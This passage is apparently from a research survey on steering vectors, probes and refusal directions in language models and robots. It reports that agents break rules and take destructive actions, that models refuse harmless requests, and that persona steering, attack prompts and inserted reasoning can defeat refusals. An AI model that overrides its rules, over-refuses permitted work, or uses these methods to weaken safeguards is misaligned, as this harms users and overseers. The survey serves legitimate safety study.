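Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models. Steering lost 84 per cent of its effect when capacity was low and 95 per cent when responsiveness was low. Poor alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. Only about 1 per cent of the possible directions had much influence on the output, and these varied with the context. Shafran and Geva then trained linear probes that could use only influential directions. This improved steering by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, but reduced detection accuracy by about 3 per cent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly concluded that adding a concept's direction has no effect when the concept is present in the activations but stored in a form that doesn't line up with the output.

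The 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, have characteristic words. A rule like "never delete the archive" has no such words to promote. Following it means making one particular tool call less likely, and the words in that call may be acceptable in another.

### Strengthening the text that has authority

Another approach is to steer the model with activations from situations in which it already obeys. Zeng (2025) found in *Who is In Charge?* that Llama-3.1-8B often ignored the system message but reliably followed an instruction that claimed the support of most professionals. Probes predicted the outcome of both kinds of conflict with an AUROC above 0.89, but the probe directions for the two kinds were almost unrelated. Zeng subtracted the average activation in system-message conflicts from the average in consensus conflicts, then added the difference to the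 model's activations in new system-message conflicts.

The test question was "What is the capital of China?". In one version, the system instruction was to use fewer than five words and the user instruction was to use more than 30. In the other, the two instructions were swapped. If the vector had restored the system instruction's priority, the answer should have become shorter in the first version and longer in the second, but it became shorter in both. Zeng concludes from this and other cases that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. The word counts could also have a simpler explanation, that the vector shortens answers. A random vector of the same length also shortened the answer in the first version.

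Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, had much more success by telling their method which text was the system's. Each attention head collects information from earlier tokens as a weighted sum:

output = Σ a(t) v(t)

where v(t) is the information available from token t and a(t) is the attention it receives. The method calculates how much the system's instruction and the user's instruction each contribute, through every head, to the score of the likeliest first token of the response. In heads where the user's contribution is larger, it multiplies v(t) by 3.5 for the system's instruction and by 0.25 for the user's. Contributions of 2 from the system and 4 from the user would become 7 and 1.

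On the conflicts from Geng and colleagues, this raised compliance with the system message from 4–18 per cent to 70–92 per cent across three models and several styles of prompt. When the system message instead included an instruction to always follow it, compliance never exceeded 32 per cent, and the balance between the two texts inside the heads barely changed.

The edit works without requiring the network to identify which instruction has priority. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues used it to favour the speaker with less authority, such as an intern who contradicts a chief executive. The share of simple prompts in which Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher-ranking speaker fell from 42.1 to 14.9 per cent. The method strengthens the influence of whatever text an engineer marks. As with an action mask, the priority rule comes from outside the network, but the network still has to work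 out what the marked text requires.

It was less effective on safety conflicts, in which users try to extract protected text or gain access that the system message denies. It raised compliance in these cases from 15.2 to 39.1 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 11.0 to 30.4 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. The best fine-tuned versions of these models scored 85.5 and 61.2 per cent. Zeng and colleagues also warn that extreme settings can raise safety scores by garbling the output, because garbled text doesn't reveal a password.

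A simpler version boosts the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, so nobody has to find the conflicting sentences. The system message was followed in 82.9 per cent of one set of conflicts, but Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.1 to 57.6. With a gentler setting, the model followed the system message in 60.6 per cent of conflicts and scored 64.2 on MMLU.

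### Rules that a model can state but doesn't keep

Models also break rules without being given a conflicting one. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Over several turns, a scripted user asked for a more novel proposal, a stronger design or one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a copy of the conversation, then continued the original without that answer.

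The models restated the constraints almost perfectly. Kruthof counted a run as "knows but violates" if the restatement was at least 80 per cent accurate and an AI judge found that the final proposal had stretched or broken a hard constraint. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate was 7.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 93.4 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, rates ranged from 42.1 to 98.7 per cent.

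The highest figures exaggerate how serious the failures were, since by Opus's scores 91 per cent of these runs had only stretched a constraint. But human raters, who didn't know which model had written each proposal, found outright violations that the AI judge missed. They marked at least one constraint as violated in 7.7 per cent of the proposals written in a single turn and in 36.6 per cent of those written under pressure.

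Accurate restatement rules out forgetting, but a model could restate the brief by copying it from the conversation. The test therefore shows that the constraints were available when the model wrote its proposal, but not that they were active in its computation at that point. Some of the departures may also be reasonable responses to the user, since a request for one more component can be hard to meet within a fixed budget.

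When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can see where it fails to follow a rule. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) sorted failures by whether the reasoning missed an instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or reached the right conclusion that the answer then violated. Missed instructions became more common in long conversations about formatting rules. In safety conflicts, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures came from ranking the instructions wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed much less often, and when it did, its reasoning was usually correct but its answer broke the rule. In one example, a model was told never to write a secret code. When asked to express its instructions as pseudocode, it noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then included it in the answer.

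Written reasoning is an incomplete record of a network's computation, but another test supports the view that models can recognise conflicts they fail to act on. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, inserted harmless conversation, and then asked for a reply in French. Compliance with the English-only rule fell from 61.7 per cent with one inserted exchange to zero with eight. When they asked the same model directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it answered correctly almost every time. Having models check the conversation for conflicts, or check and rewrite their own drafts, removed 81 to 99 per cent of formatting failures, depending on the model.

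Models can also obey a rule that they mostly fail to state. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of answers that avoided all five rose from 4 to about 90 per cent. But when the models were asked what they avoided, the average number of these ingredients they named fell from 0.48 before training to 0.16 after training on example recipes and 0.07 after training by rewards. The trained models also became less likely to mention the banned ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use. The training seems to have suppressed certain words in general instead of teaching a rule about the model's own recipes.

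Agarwal then trained probes to predict, before the model wrote a recipe, which of the five ingredients it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. It therefore closed about 28 per cent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Asking the model which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes better, at 87.8 per cent. The probe's advantage over the baseline came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, whose use depends heavily on the cuisine. As Agarwal points out, the probe may have detected only that a Scandinavian salmon dish doesn't need soy sauce.

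The probe's data give another reason to doubt that it found the trained rule. Garlic appeared in 81 per cent of the recipes, but a model that leaves out all five ingredients 90 per cent of the time could not have written them. The probe was therefore probably reading ordinary cooking knowledge.

### Steering in place of an instruction

If a direction in the activations fully captured a rule, adding it should make the model follow the rule without any instruction in the prompt. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RealControlBench* with five constraints that a program can check: write in lowercase, use one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". They built steering vectors from 1,014 questions, each with and without the instruction, and applied the vectors to other questions with no instruction. Besides following the constraint,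 a response had to be coherent and answer the question.

| Model | No steering or instruction | Best steering method | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

Steering worked best for lowercase text and always failed for the fixed ending. The difference makes sense if a steering vector pushes in the same direction at every token. Writing in lowercase requires a similar preference throughout the response, while the fixed ending requires about four specific tokens in the right order at one place. Many prohibitions are more like the fixed ending. For example, an agent that must protect one archive needs a strong signal when it is about to write that archive's name in a delete command, and no signal otherwise.

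The benchmark also tested whether agents call a tool, ask for missing information, or hold back when no suitable tool exists. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method made the right first decision slightly more often than prompting did (42.0 against 40.5 per cent). But once the user had supplied the missing information, the steered model completed the call less often (16.25 against 24.5 per cent).

### Robots that follow habit instead of the instruction

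Robots make it easier to study how an instruction can be overridden, because researchers can keep the scene fixed and change only the words. But a robot may also understand a rule and lack the skill to carry it out. In *ICLWorld*, a benchmark from November 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues gave agents unusual rules for tasks on computers and with a simulated robot. GPT-6 Astra answered 98 per cent of questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20 per cent of the robot tasks. With written rules, it completed 76 per cent of the computer tasks, so much of the shortfall with the robot probably comes from difficulty handling objects.

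*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies world action models, which predict both the next video frames and a robot's movements. The LIBERO-CF benchmark gives these models new instructions in familiar scenes. To distinguish failure to follow an instruction from lack of skill, the paper also records which object the robot reached for. One model, OpenWAM, carried out the new instruction in 5.1 per cent of trials and the old task from its training in 80.9 per cent, so it usually had the skill to complete a task but did not follow the instruction.

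The researchers fitted linear probes to predict whether each patch of the camera image showed the object named in the instruction. Accuracy averaged 51.5 per cent across all layers and parts of the network, barely better than guessing. They then trained a second version of the model on demonstrations in which the same scene required different actions under different instructions. Probes on this version averaged 77.5 per cent accuracy, and it followed instructions much more often.

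Ji and colleagues explain the disobedience as a competition between two signals. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B, and the model habitually picks up B. Let v(A) and v(B) be the parts of the activations that describe how the objects look, P a habit signal attached to B, and I an instruction signal attached to whichever object the instruction names:

| Instruction | Activation at A | Activation at B |
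|---|---|---|
| "Pick up A" | v(A) + I | v(B) + P |
| "Pick up B" | v(A) | v(B) + P + I |

If P is stronger than I, the robot picks up B whatever it hears. To measure I, the researchers ran the same scene with both instructions and subtracted the activation at B from the activation at A:

- under "pick up A", D(A) = v(A) − v(B) − P + I
- under "pick up B", D(B) = v(A) − v(B) − P − I

Half the difference between D(A) and D(B) is I, the instruction signal. Half their sum is U = v(A) − v(B) − P, which mixes the habit signal with the objects' appearance. This method can therefore isolate the instruction signal but not the habit signal.

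The researchers tested the explanation's two predictions on tasks that involved picking up an object, without retraining the model. Adding 32 times I at the named object raised OpenWAM's success rate from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent, and raised the share of trials in which the robot reached for the right object from 7.0 to 80.0 per cent. Moving the habit signal, with U averaged over many scenes, from the usual object to the named one raised the success rate to 50.8 per cent.

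These are strong results, but the edits used information that the robot wouldn't normally have, because the researchers knew where the named object was and changed the activations there. The edits were also very large. In one layer, the average length of I was 3.4 and that of U was 26.1, so 32 times I would be about four times as long as U. An edit of that size may do more than decide between two nearly tied options. It does show that later layers can act on a signal in this direction.

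### Training a signal to be easier to read

Ji and colleagues also strengthened the instruction signal through training. They attached small linear classifiers to three layers and trained them, together with the rest of the network, to mark the part of the image that showed the named object. They paired recorded scenes with alternative instructions, without providing demonstrations of the new tasks, and discarded the classifiers after training. OpenWAM's success rate on LIBERO-CF rose from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent, and the share of trials in which it reached for the right object rose from 14.4 to 90.3 per cent.

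The competition between signals can explain why this works. One set of classifier weights w has to favour A under one instruction and B under the other, so

w·(U + I) > 0 and w·(U − I) < 0

which together require w·I > |w·U|. The network can meet this condition by making I larger. In the layer that the researchers measured, the length of I rose from 3.4 to 14.1, while U shrank only from 26.1 to 22.9, and both kept nearly the same direction. Training seems to have amplified a signal that was already there.

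The validity classifiers of Zabounidis and colleagues worked similarly, but their agent still needed an outside mask. The robot did not need one, perhaps because its later layers already responded to the instruction signal, so strengthening that signal was enough.

The experiment doesn't prove that linear readability itself helped. The training also taught the network which object each new instruction named, and the same labels might have helped with a more complicated classifier. The benefits also varied. OpenWAM succeeded in 49.6 per cent of trials in scenes for which the researchers had withheld all such labels. The model LingBot-VA improved only from 12.3 to 29.8 per cent on LIBERO-CF, and it became much worse at grasping objects on a different set of placement tasks. In tests with a real robot, the demonstrations had shown only presses of a red button. All three models pressed the green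 or blue button correctly in 10 trials out of 10 after the extra training, while two of them never did without it.

### Unused or outcompeted

When a network encodes a rule but breaks it, later layers may never use the information, or they may use it but give more weight to something else. Strengthening the rule's signal should change nothing if later layers don't use it, but if another signal outweighs it, strengthening the rule's signal or weakening the other should change behaviour.

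For the robots, the evidence favours competition, because both kinds of edit worked. It also favours competition for the content of system instructions in language models. When Zeng and colleagues amplified the system's text and weakened the user's, the models began to write in the language or at the length the system had requested, so the heads were already passing on usable information about that request. The best-separating direction in Llama-3.1-8B looks more like unused information, since pushing along it hardly raised compliance. But a probe can combine a signal that affects behaviour with others that only accompany it, so a failure along one direction doesn't show that the network ignores the outcome the probe predicts.

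The system message's priority is separate from the content of its instruction. In the successful experiments, people set this priority by marking which text to amplify. Models such as Gemma-4-31B must use the role markers in some way, since they follow an instruction much more often when it is moved into the system message. But Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered only Llama-3.1-8B, which shows no such increase, so their work can't show how a model that does prioritize the system message represents that priority.

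Competition is the more hopeful explanation for enforcement because engineers would have a signal to strengthen. But a boost large enough to overcome a habit of picking up the red cup may be too small to block a useful but forbidden command, and a permanently larger boost would damage other abilities, as the MMLU scores showed.

Most of these experiments also use choices between harmless options, such as JSON or plain text, or a red or a green button. Balp-Straffon and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their findings apply to safety-critical conflicts. The exceptions are the protected-text conflicts, where steering was much less effective, and purely behavioural tests. One such test, *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), compared what agents did when the same rule came from the user and when it appeared in a document in their working environment. Without the added persistence that the benchmark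 also tests, Gemma 4 31B broke 1.5 per cent of the rules from users and 66.0 per cent of those in documents. Across models, violations that involved destructive actions were 38 percentage points more common when the rule was in a document. The agents may never have read some of the documents, or may have given them less weight because they have learned to distrust instructions planted in tool results, but it is impossible to tell without their activations.

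An engineer would also have to amplify a different kind of signal for a prohibition than for these tasks. Strengthening the signal for "Pick up the green cup" leads to a definite action, because the instruction identifies an object for the robot to approach. "Do not delete the archive" identifies something to avoid without specifying what to do instead. The best-studied case in which a language model does have a ready alternative is the refusal of harmful requests, where training has established what it writes when it declines.

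## Refusal as an internal signal that a request is not allowed

Refusals are easy to recognise because they often begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Researchers can therefore compare the activations that precede a refusal with those that precede an answer.

### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made this comparison in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to respond. For each layer and token position, they subtracted one average activation from the other:

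r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

They kept the direction that controlled refusal best on a further 32 instructions of each kind while changing other behaviour least.

Adding r to the activations at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B normally lists three benefits of yoga when asked, but with r added, it refused and warned that yoga can be dangerous. Weakening the signal also weakens refusal, so the signal helps determine how the models respond.

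In the yoga reply, the model declined and also described yoga as harmful, which shows an ambiguity in the method. The subtraction can't separate a judgement that a request is harmful from a decision to refuse it, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones.

### One direction or several

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for regions of activation space, which they call cones, where every direction controls refusal. Each cone contains every weighted sum λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ of a set of perpendicular directions b, with no negative weights λ. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

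In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by reason. Their 11 sets of requests included harmful requests, requests that lacked necessary information, requests the model had no means of carrying out, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Each set gave a different direction. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

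Joad and colleagues then steered models along each direction on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. Every direction had much the same effect. As the steering strength increased, the models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, until they refused nearly everything. The wording differed, since some directions led the model to cite a policy and others led it to ask for clarification. A sparse autoencoder showed a similar pattern, with a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a style or topic.

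A direction computed from incomplete requests therefore also makes a model decline dangerous requests. An engineer can use any of these directions to make a model decline more often, but none of them limits the effect to requests that a particular rule forbids.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal, which the original subtraction had mixed. According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), they found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. A model can answer a request even when its activations mark the request as harmful.

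Ifebi and colleagues report a similar gap across languages. In some languages with less training data, linear probes still detected harmful requests with an AUROC of at least 0.85, yet the models often failed to refuse them. They suggest that the harm signal is present but too poorly aligned with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. But they trained separate probes for each language, on pairs of requests that differed only in the harmful phrase. The probes may have learned to recognise wording that the model doesn't connect with harm.

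Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied what a model's decision to refuse depends on. The study covers OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b, but its main experiment uses only OLMo, whose developer publishes copies of the model saved throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral with neutral passages from three datasets to find a small set of directions for moral content. In OLMo, these directions were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model, so OLMo acquired it mostly in later training.

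The main experiment used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's funds and one for help with managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the processing of the other, then measured the shift along two directions, one for refusal and one for judging conduct right or wrong. Further runs copied only k directions of moral content:

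R(k) = (shift from copying k moral directions) / (shift from copying everything)

| Moral directions copied | R(k) for moral judgement | R(k) for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying a single direction for harm produced 33% of the shift in refusal, at least as much as any set of moral directions. Wider moral content continued to affect OLMo's moral judgement but added nothing to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals draw on a narrow harm signal and leave most of the model's moral content unused.

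However, the experiment leaves much of refusal unexplained. About 76 per cent of the shift came from outside the 16 moral directions, and the harm direction alone accounts for only a third. Reblitz-Richardson estimates the difference between judgement and refusal at 0.21, but the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero, running from −0.07 to 0.39. The experiment also measured a shift in activations rather than actual refusals. In a related test, OLMo refused only about 17 per cent of requests with the most harmful intent.

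The other models don't all fit the same account. In Llama, moral content produced 0.85 of the shift in refusal and 0.79 of the shift in judgement, while harm alone produced 0.59 of the shift in refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw on much broader moral content than harm. In Qwen, moral content produced 0.54 of the shift in refusal and harm alone produced 0.38, but 19 pairs were too few to settle the question. The evidence for gpt-oss is only correlational. Its refusal direction was more similar to harm (0.49) than to the rest of its moral content (0.13).

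### Refusing too much, and the role of persona

If refusal depends on a rough signal for harm, models should sometimes refuse harmless requests that look harmful. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied these over-refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, such as a refusal to identify the sentiment of a sentence about killing. They compared 48 over-refusals, all on translation or sentiment analysis tasks, with 75 refusals of harmful requests.

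Refusals of harmful requests had much the same direction whatever the task. Over-refusals varied by task, and their activations stayed close to those for requests of the same type that the model answered. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction. Maskey and colleagues argue that a general reduction in refusal is therefore the wrong correction, and they compared it with a correction that depends on the task:

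| Correction | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| General reduction in refusal | 25% | 20% |
| Task-specific steering | 0% | 30% |

The task-specific method was better on both measures, but it still eliminated more than half of the correct refusals. Maskey and colleagues used small samples and ran each evaluation only once.

Refusal also depends on the persona that a model adopts. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered two models towards a compliant persona and gave them 313 harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 69.0 to 31.9 per cent. However, 56 per cent of Llama's responses were incoherent or otherwise degraded, so it did not answer every prompt that it stopped refusing. In Llama, the persona direction was roughly perpendicular to the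 refusal direction (cosine similarity −0.18), so the steering did more than subtract the refusal signal.

Zhong and Li argue that the refusal signal still forms, but the persona stops later layers from turning it into a refusal. Llama refused 2.6 per cent of prompts when they strengthened the signal before the layer where they had added the persona, and 65.5 per cent when they strengthened it at two later layers.

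In their most striking result, removing the persona direction brought refusal back to 96.8 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they removed the direction at the layer where they had just added it, which largely undid their own edit. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and that restored refusal to 85.9 per cent. Removing a random direction at the same later layer left refusal at 1.6 per cent.

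A monitor that reads an earlier layer could in principle detect a refusal signal that never reaches the output, and block the response. But the earlier layers were intact in these experiments because Zhong and Li added the persona at a later layer. A persona that develops during a conversation might affect the earlier layers too.

### Does the signal track permission?

A hospital may let its pharmacists ask an assistant what dose of a medicine is lethal, while a homework service for children forbids the same question. A signal that represents permission would have to differ between the two deployments even though the request is worded identically.

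Arditi and colleagues, Joad and colleagues, and Reblitz-Richardson all built their refusal directions by comparing different requests, instead of comparing one request under different permissions. None of them built the directions to detect whether a request is allowed. Over-refusal research has the same problem, because someone has to decide which refusals are errors. For example, Maskey and colleagues count it as an error to refuse to translate a question about making a poisonous gas, since translation is a legitimate task, but a school might want its assistant to refuse.

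A direct test would reverse the permissions. Suppose the hospital's assistant may discuss lethal doses but may not help with school essays, and the homework service has the opposite rules. A linear probe might try to predict permission by adding a score for the request to a score for the deployment:

- total for the two permitted cases = dose + hospital + essay + school
- total for the two forbidden cases = essay + hospital + dose + school

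The two permitted cases have the same total score as the two forbidden ones, so no choice of scores can place both permitted cases above both forbidden ones. A linear probe could separate them only if the network had already combined the request with the deployment's rules. A signal for harm would fail to separate them because it depends mainly on the request.

Some evidence suggests that refusal could respond to permission if a network computed it. Joad and colleagues found that missing information and missing abilities can lead to refusal, just as harm can. In gpt-oss-20b, the written reasoning before an answer can also change the decision. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that portrayed 7 harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all 7. A model might similarly reason about who is asking and what the operator allows. This flexibility is also a weakness, because reasoning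 that favoured the request turned 6 out of 10 refusals into answers.

Current evidence suggests that the refusal direction indicates when the model is about to decline a request, often because the request appears harmful. It is not known to represent whether an instruction or policy allows the request. Many forbidden actions, such as deleting a protected archive, would not look harmful.

### Side effects of steering

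Even without a signal for permission, an engineer could steer a model towards caution to try to reduce rule-breaking. But steering towards refusal makes the model decline permitted requests and may also change behaviour unrelated to the rule.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B across 67 behaviours, including concision, initiative and detecting harmful intent. In each model, 47 to 52 of the steering directions reliably changed their target behaviour. For each of these directions, Ong and colleagues generated responses to 96 prompts at five steering strengths. Another language model scored every response for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The size of a side effect is the slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength, multiplied by the range of strengths.

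Steering one behaviour caused an average of about 22 to 33 statistically significant side effects, or 33 to 50 per cent of those possible. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Some directions were much more selective than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

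Many of the effects shared one pattern, a shift between elaborate and terse answers, which explained about 64 per cent of the variance. The exact counts depend on the scoring model. A second model gave closely matching scores, but human raters reproduced the first model's ordering on only 4 of 15 main behaviours.

Steering a model for some other purpose can also make it less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. With plain harmful requests, the share of unsafe responses usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple attack prompts, which try to get around a model's refusal training, steering towards some traits raised that share by as much as 57 points, while steering towards others lowered it by as much as 50. One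 of the directions that made models safer also made them refuse many more harmless requests.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues attribute these changes to the steering directions' overlap with the refusal direction. Under one type of attack, this overlap, measured by cosine similarity, explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in the steering directions' effects on safety in five of the six models, but only 2 per cent in the smallest model.

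Ong and colleagues argue against using this similarity as a safety check. In their data, it had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. They also show that no similarity score can fully predict side effects, because the score is the same in both directions and the effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

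The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested a smaller set of traits and counted unsafe responses to attack prompts, whereas Ong and colleagues scored refusal on a mixture of ordinary and borderline requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues also found evidence that overlap is only part of the cause. When they removed the overlapping component from their steering vectors, the changes in safety shrank by only about 11 to 25 per cent on average, depending on the model. High similarity is therefore a useful warning, but a steering direction may still be unsafe without it.

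Ong and colleagues propose a forecast instead. They fit a linear map W that predicts how activations change between the layer where the steering occurs and a later one, and a linear probe r(j) that detects behaviour j at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering direction v(i) on behaviour j is

M(i, j) = r(j) · W v(i)

Both parts need only unsteered text. For the largest predicted effects, the forecast was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. The forecast could help an engineer decide which behaviours to test, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

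### Reducing the side effects

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) try to repair the steering vector itself. Their method, CAST, learns a direction to ablate from the vector, because they argue that the part that damages safety isn't necessarily the known refusal direction. Training searches for the direction that best preserves refusal of harmful requests, under the constraints that steering keeps most of its intended effect and false refusals don't increase. It puts more weight on a constraint whenever the current solution violates it.

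Li and Kasneci tested three steered traits under seven conditions, one with plain requests and six with attacks. These are the average shares of harmful requests that produced unsafe responses:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
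| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The improvement also held for three attacks that CAST was not trained on. On average, the repaired vectors kept between 88 and 113 per cent of the intended effect, depending on the model. False refusals on borderline harmless prompts were at most 3.2 percentage points above the rate without steering. In a test on Llama, false refusals rose by 13 points without the limit on them and by 50 points without either limit.

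Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. However, the steered Qwen models were safer than the unsteered ones, which suggests that CAST does more than remove damage. CAST's training rewards any increase in refusal that stays within the limits, so the repaired vector may itself push towards refusal. The main tests also covered only traits that are easy to steer.

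Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, aim to protect a model's other abilities in general. Their method, COAST, looks for a new activation x that has the same length as the original h and a chosen similarity to the target direction. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it picks the one with the lowest

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

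The matrix Σ penalizes changes to directions that are strongly active in ordinary text. Suppose one edit shifts a common feature with a weight of 4 by 0.3, and another shifts a rare feature with a weight of 0.2 by 0.5. The damage is the weight times the square of the shift, which gives 0.36 for the first edit and 0.05 for the second. The second edit is therefore the better choice, even though its shift is larger.

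In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as this measure of damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks. At the same level of steering success, COAST was up to 20 per cent more accurate than simply adding a vector. It added 0.9 to 4 per cent overhead when running the model.

However, protecting common features may leave safety features unprotected. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo's refusal direction is among the directions along which activations vary least. If other models are similar, COAST could penalize changes to refusal only lightly, unless an engineer gave refusal extra weight. Nguyen and colleagues allow for such weights, but they also measure steering by how well it overcomes refusals, so precise steering could also help someone weaken a safeguard.

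CAST and COAST both reduce the damage from a chosen steering intervention, but neither determines which requests a rule forbids. Steering only when a detector flags a violation can limit the harm to permitted requests, but the detector must then recognise what each deployment forbids, even when users try to disguise it.

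## Tests under unfamiliar inputs and adversarial pressure

Suppose an agent has orders not to delete an archive, and a probe reads from its activations whether a deletion is forbidden. Both work well in testing. In an unfamiliar conversation, or one in which somebody is trying to cause a deletion, three things can go wrong:

- The network's own representation becomes wrong. The activations mark the deletion as permitted, and the probe reads them correctly.
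- The representation stays right, but the network doesn't act on it. The activations mark the deletion as forbidden, and the agent starts to delete the archive anyway.
- The probe stops reading a representation that is still there. The activations mark the deletion as forbidden along a different direction, so the probe misses it, whether or not the agent obeys.

The remedy depends on what failed. A monitor can still catch an agent that ignores a correct representation. An outdated probe may only need refitting on newer examples. If the representation itself is wrong, the network needs better training or a check outside the network.

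One way to tell these failures apart is to fit a second probe on the new inputs and look at the model's action as well:

| Failure | Original probe | Refitted probe | Model's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong representation | Wrong | Wrong | Fits the wrong status |
| Ignored representation | Right | Right | Breaks the rule |
| Outdated probe | Wrong | Right | May still follow the rule |

The refitted probe can also mislead if it misses nonlinearly encoded information or learns an incidental feature of the new inputs. Few studies refit the probe, so the cause of a failure is often unknown.

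### Game models away from their training games

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model with no information about the board can always give every column a probability of 1/7 and still predict a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

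Vafa and colleagues used longer continuations to test the two Othello models from Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and one on random legal games. In one test, they took pairs of openings that lead to the same board. They generated 30 continuations after the first opening, using only moves the model gave a probability above 1 per cent, and checked whether those moves also passed 1 per cent after the second opening. A single mismatch meant the pair failed. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 and the championship model scored 0.00, so the championship model's predictions depended on how the game had reached the board as well as the board itself.

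That zero exaggerates the problem. A model trained on championship games learns which moves are good, so it could give a weak but legal move a probability of 1.2 per cent after one opening and 0.8 per cent after the other. If the test's cutoff fell between those figures, it would count this as a disagreement about legality. A model of New York taxi routes in the same paper also suggests that the test is strict. The model passed for only half of the states, yet 97 per cent of its trips remained valid when the researchers replaced half of its turns with random valid ones.

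A second experiment with the Othello models avoids this difficulty, because it counts only illegal moves. The researchers let each model generate whole games and occasionally replaced its move with a random legal one:

| Share of moves replaced | Valid games, championship model | Valid games, random-play model |
|---|---|---|
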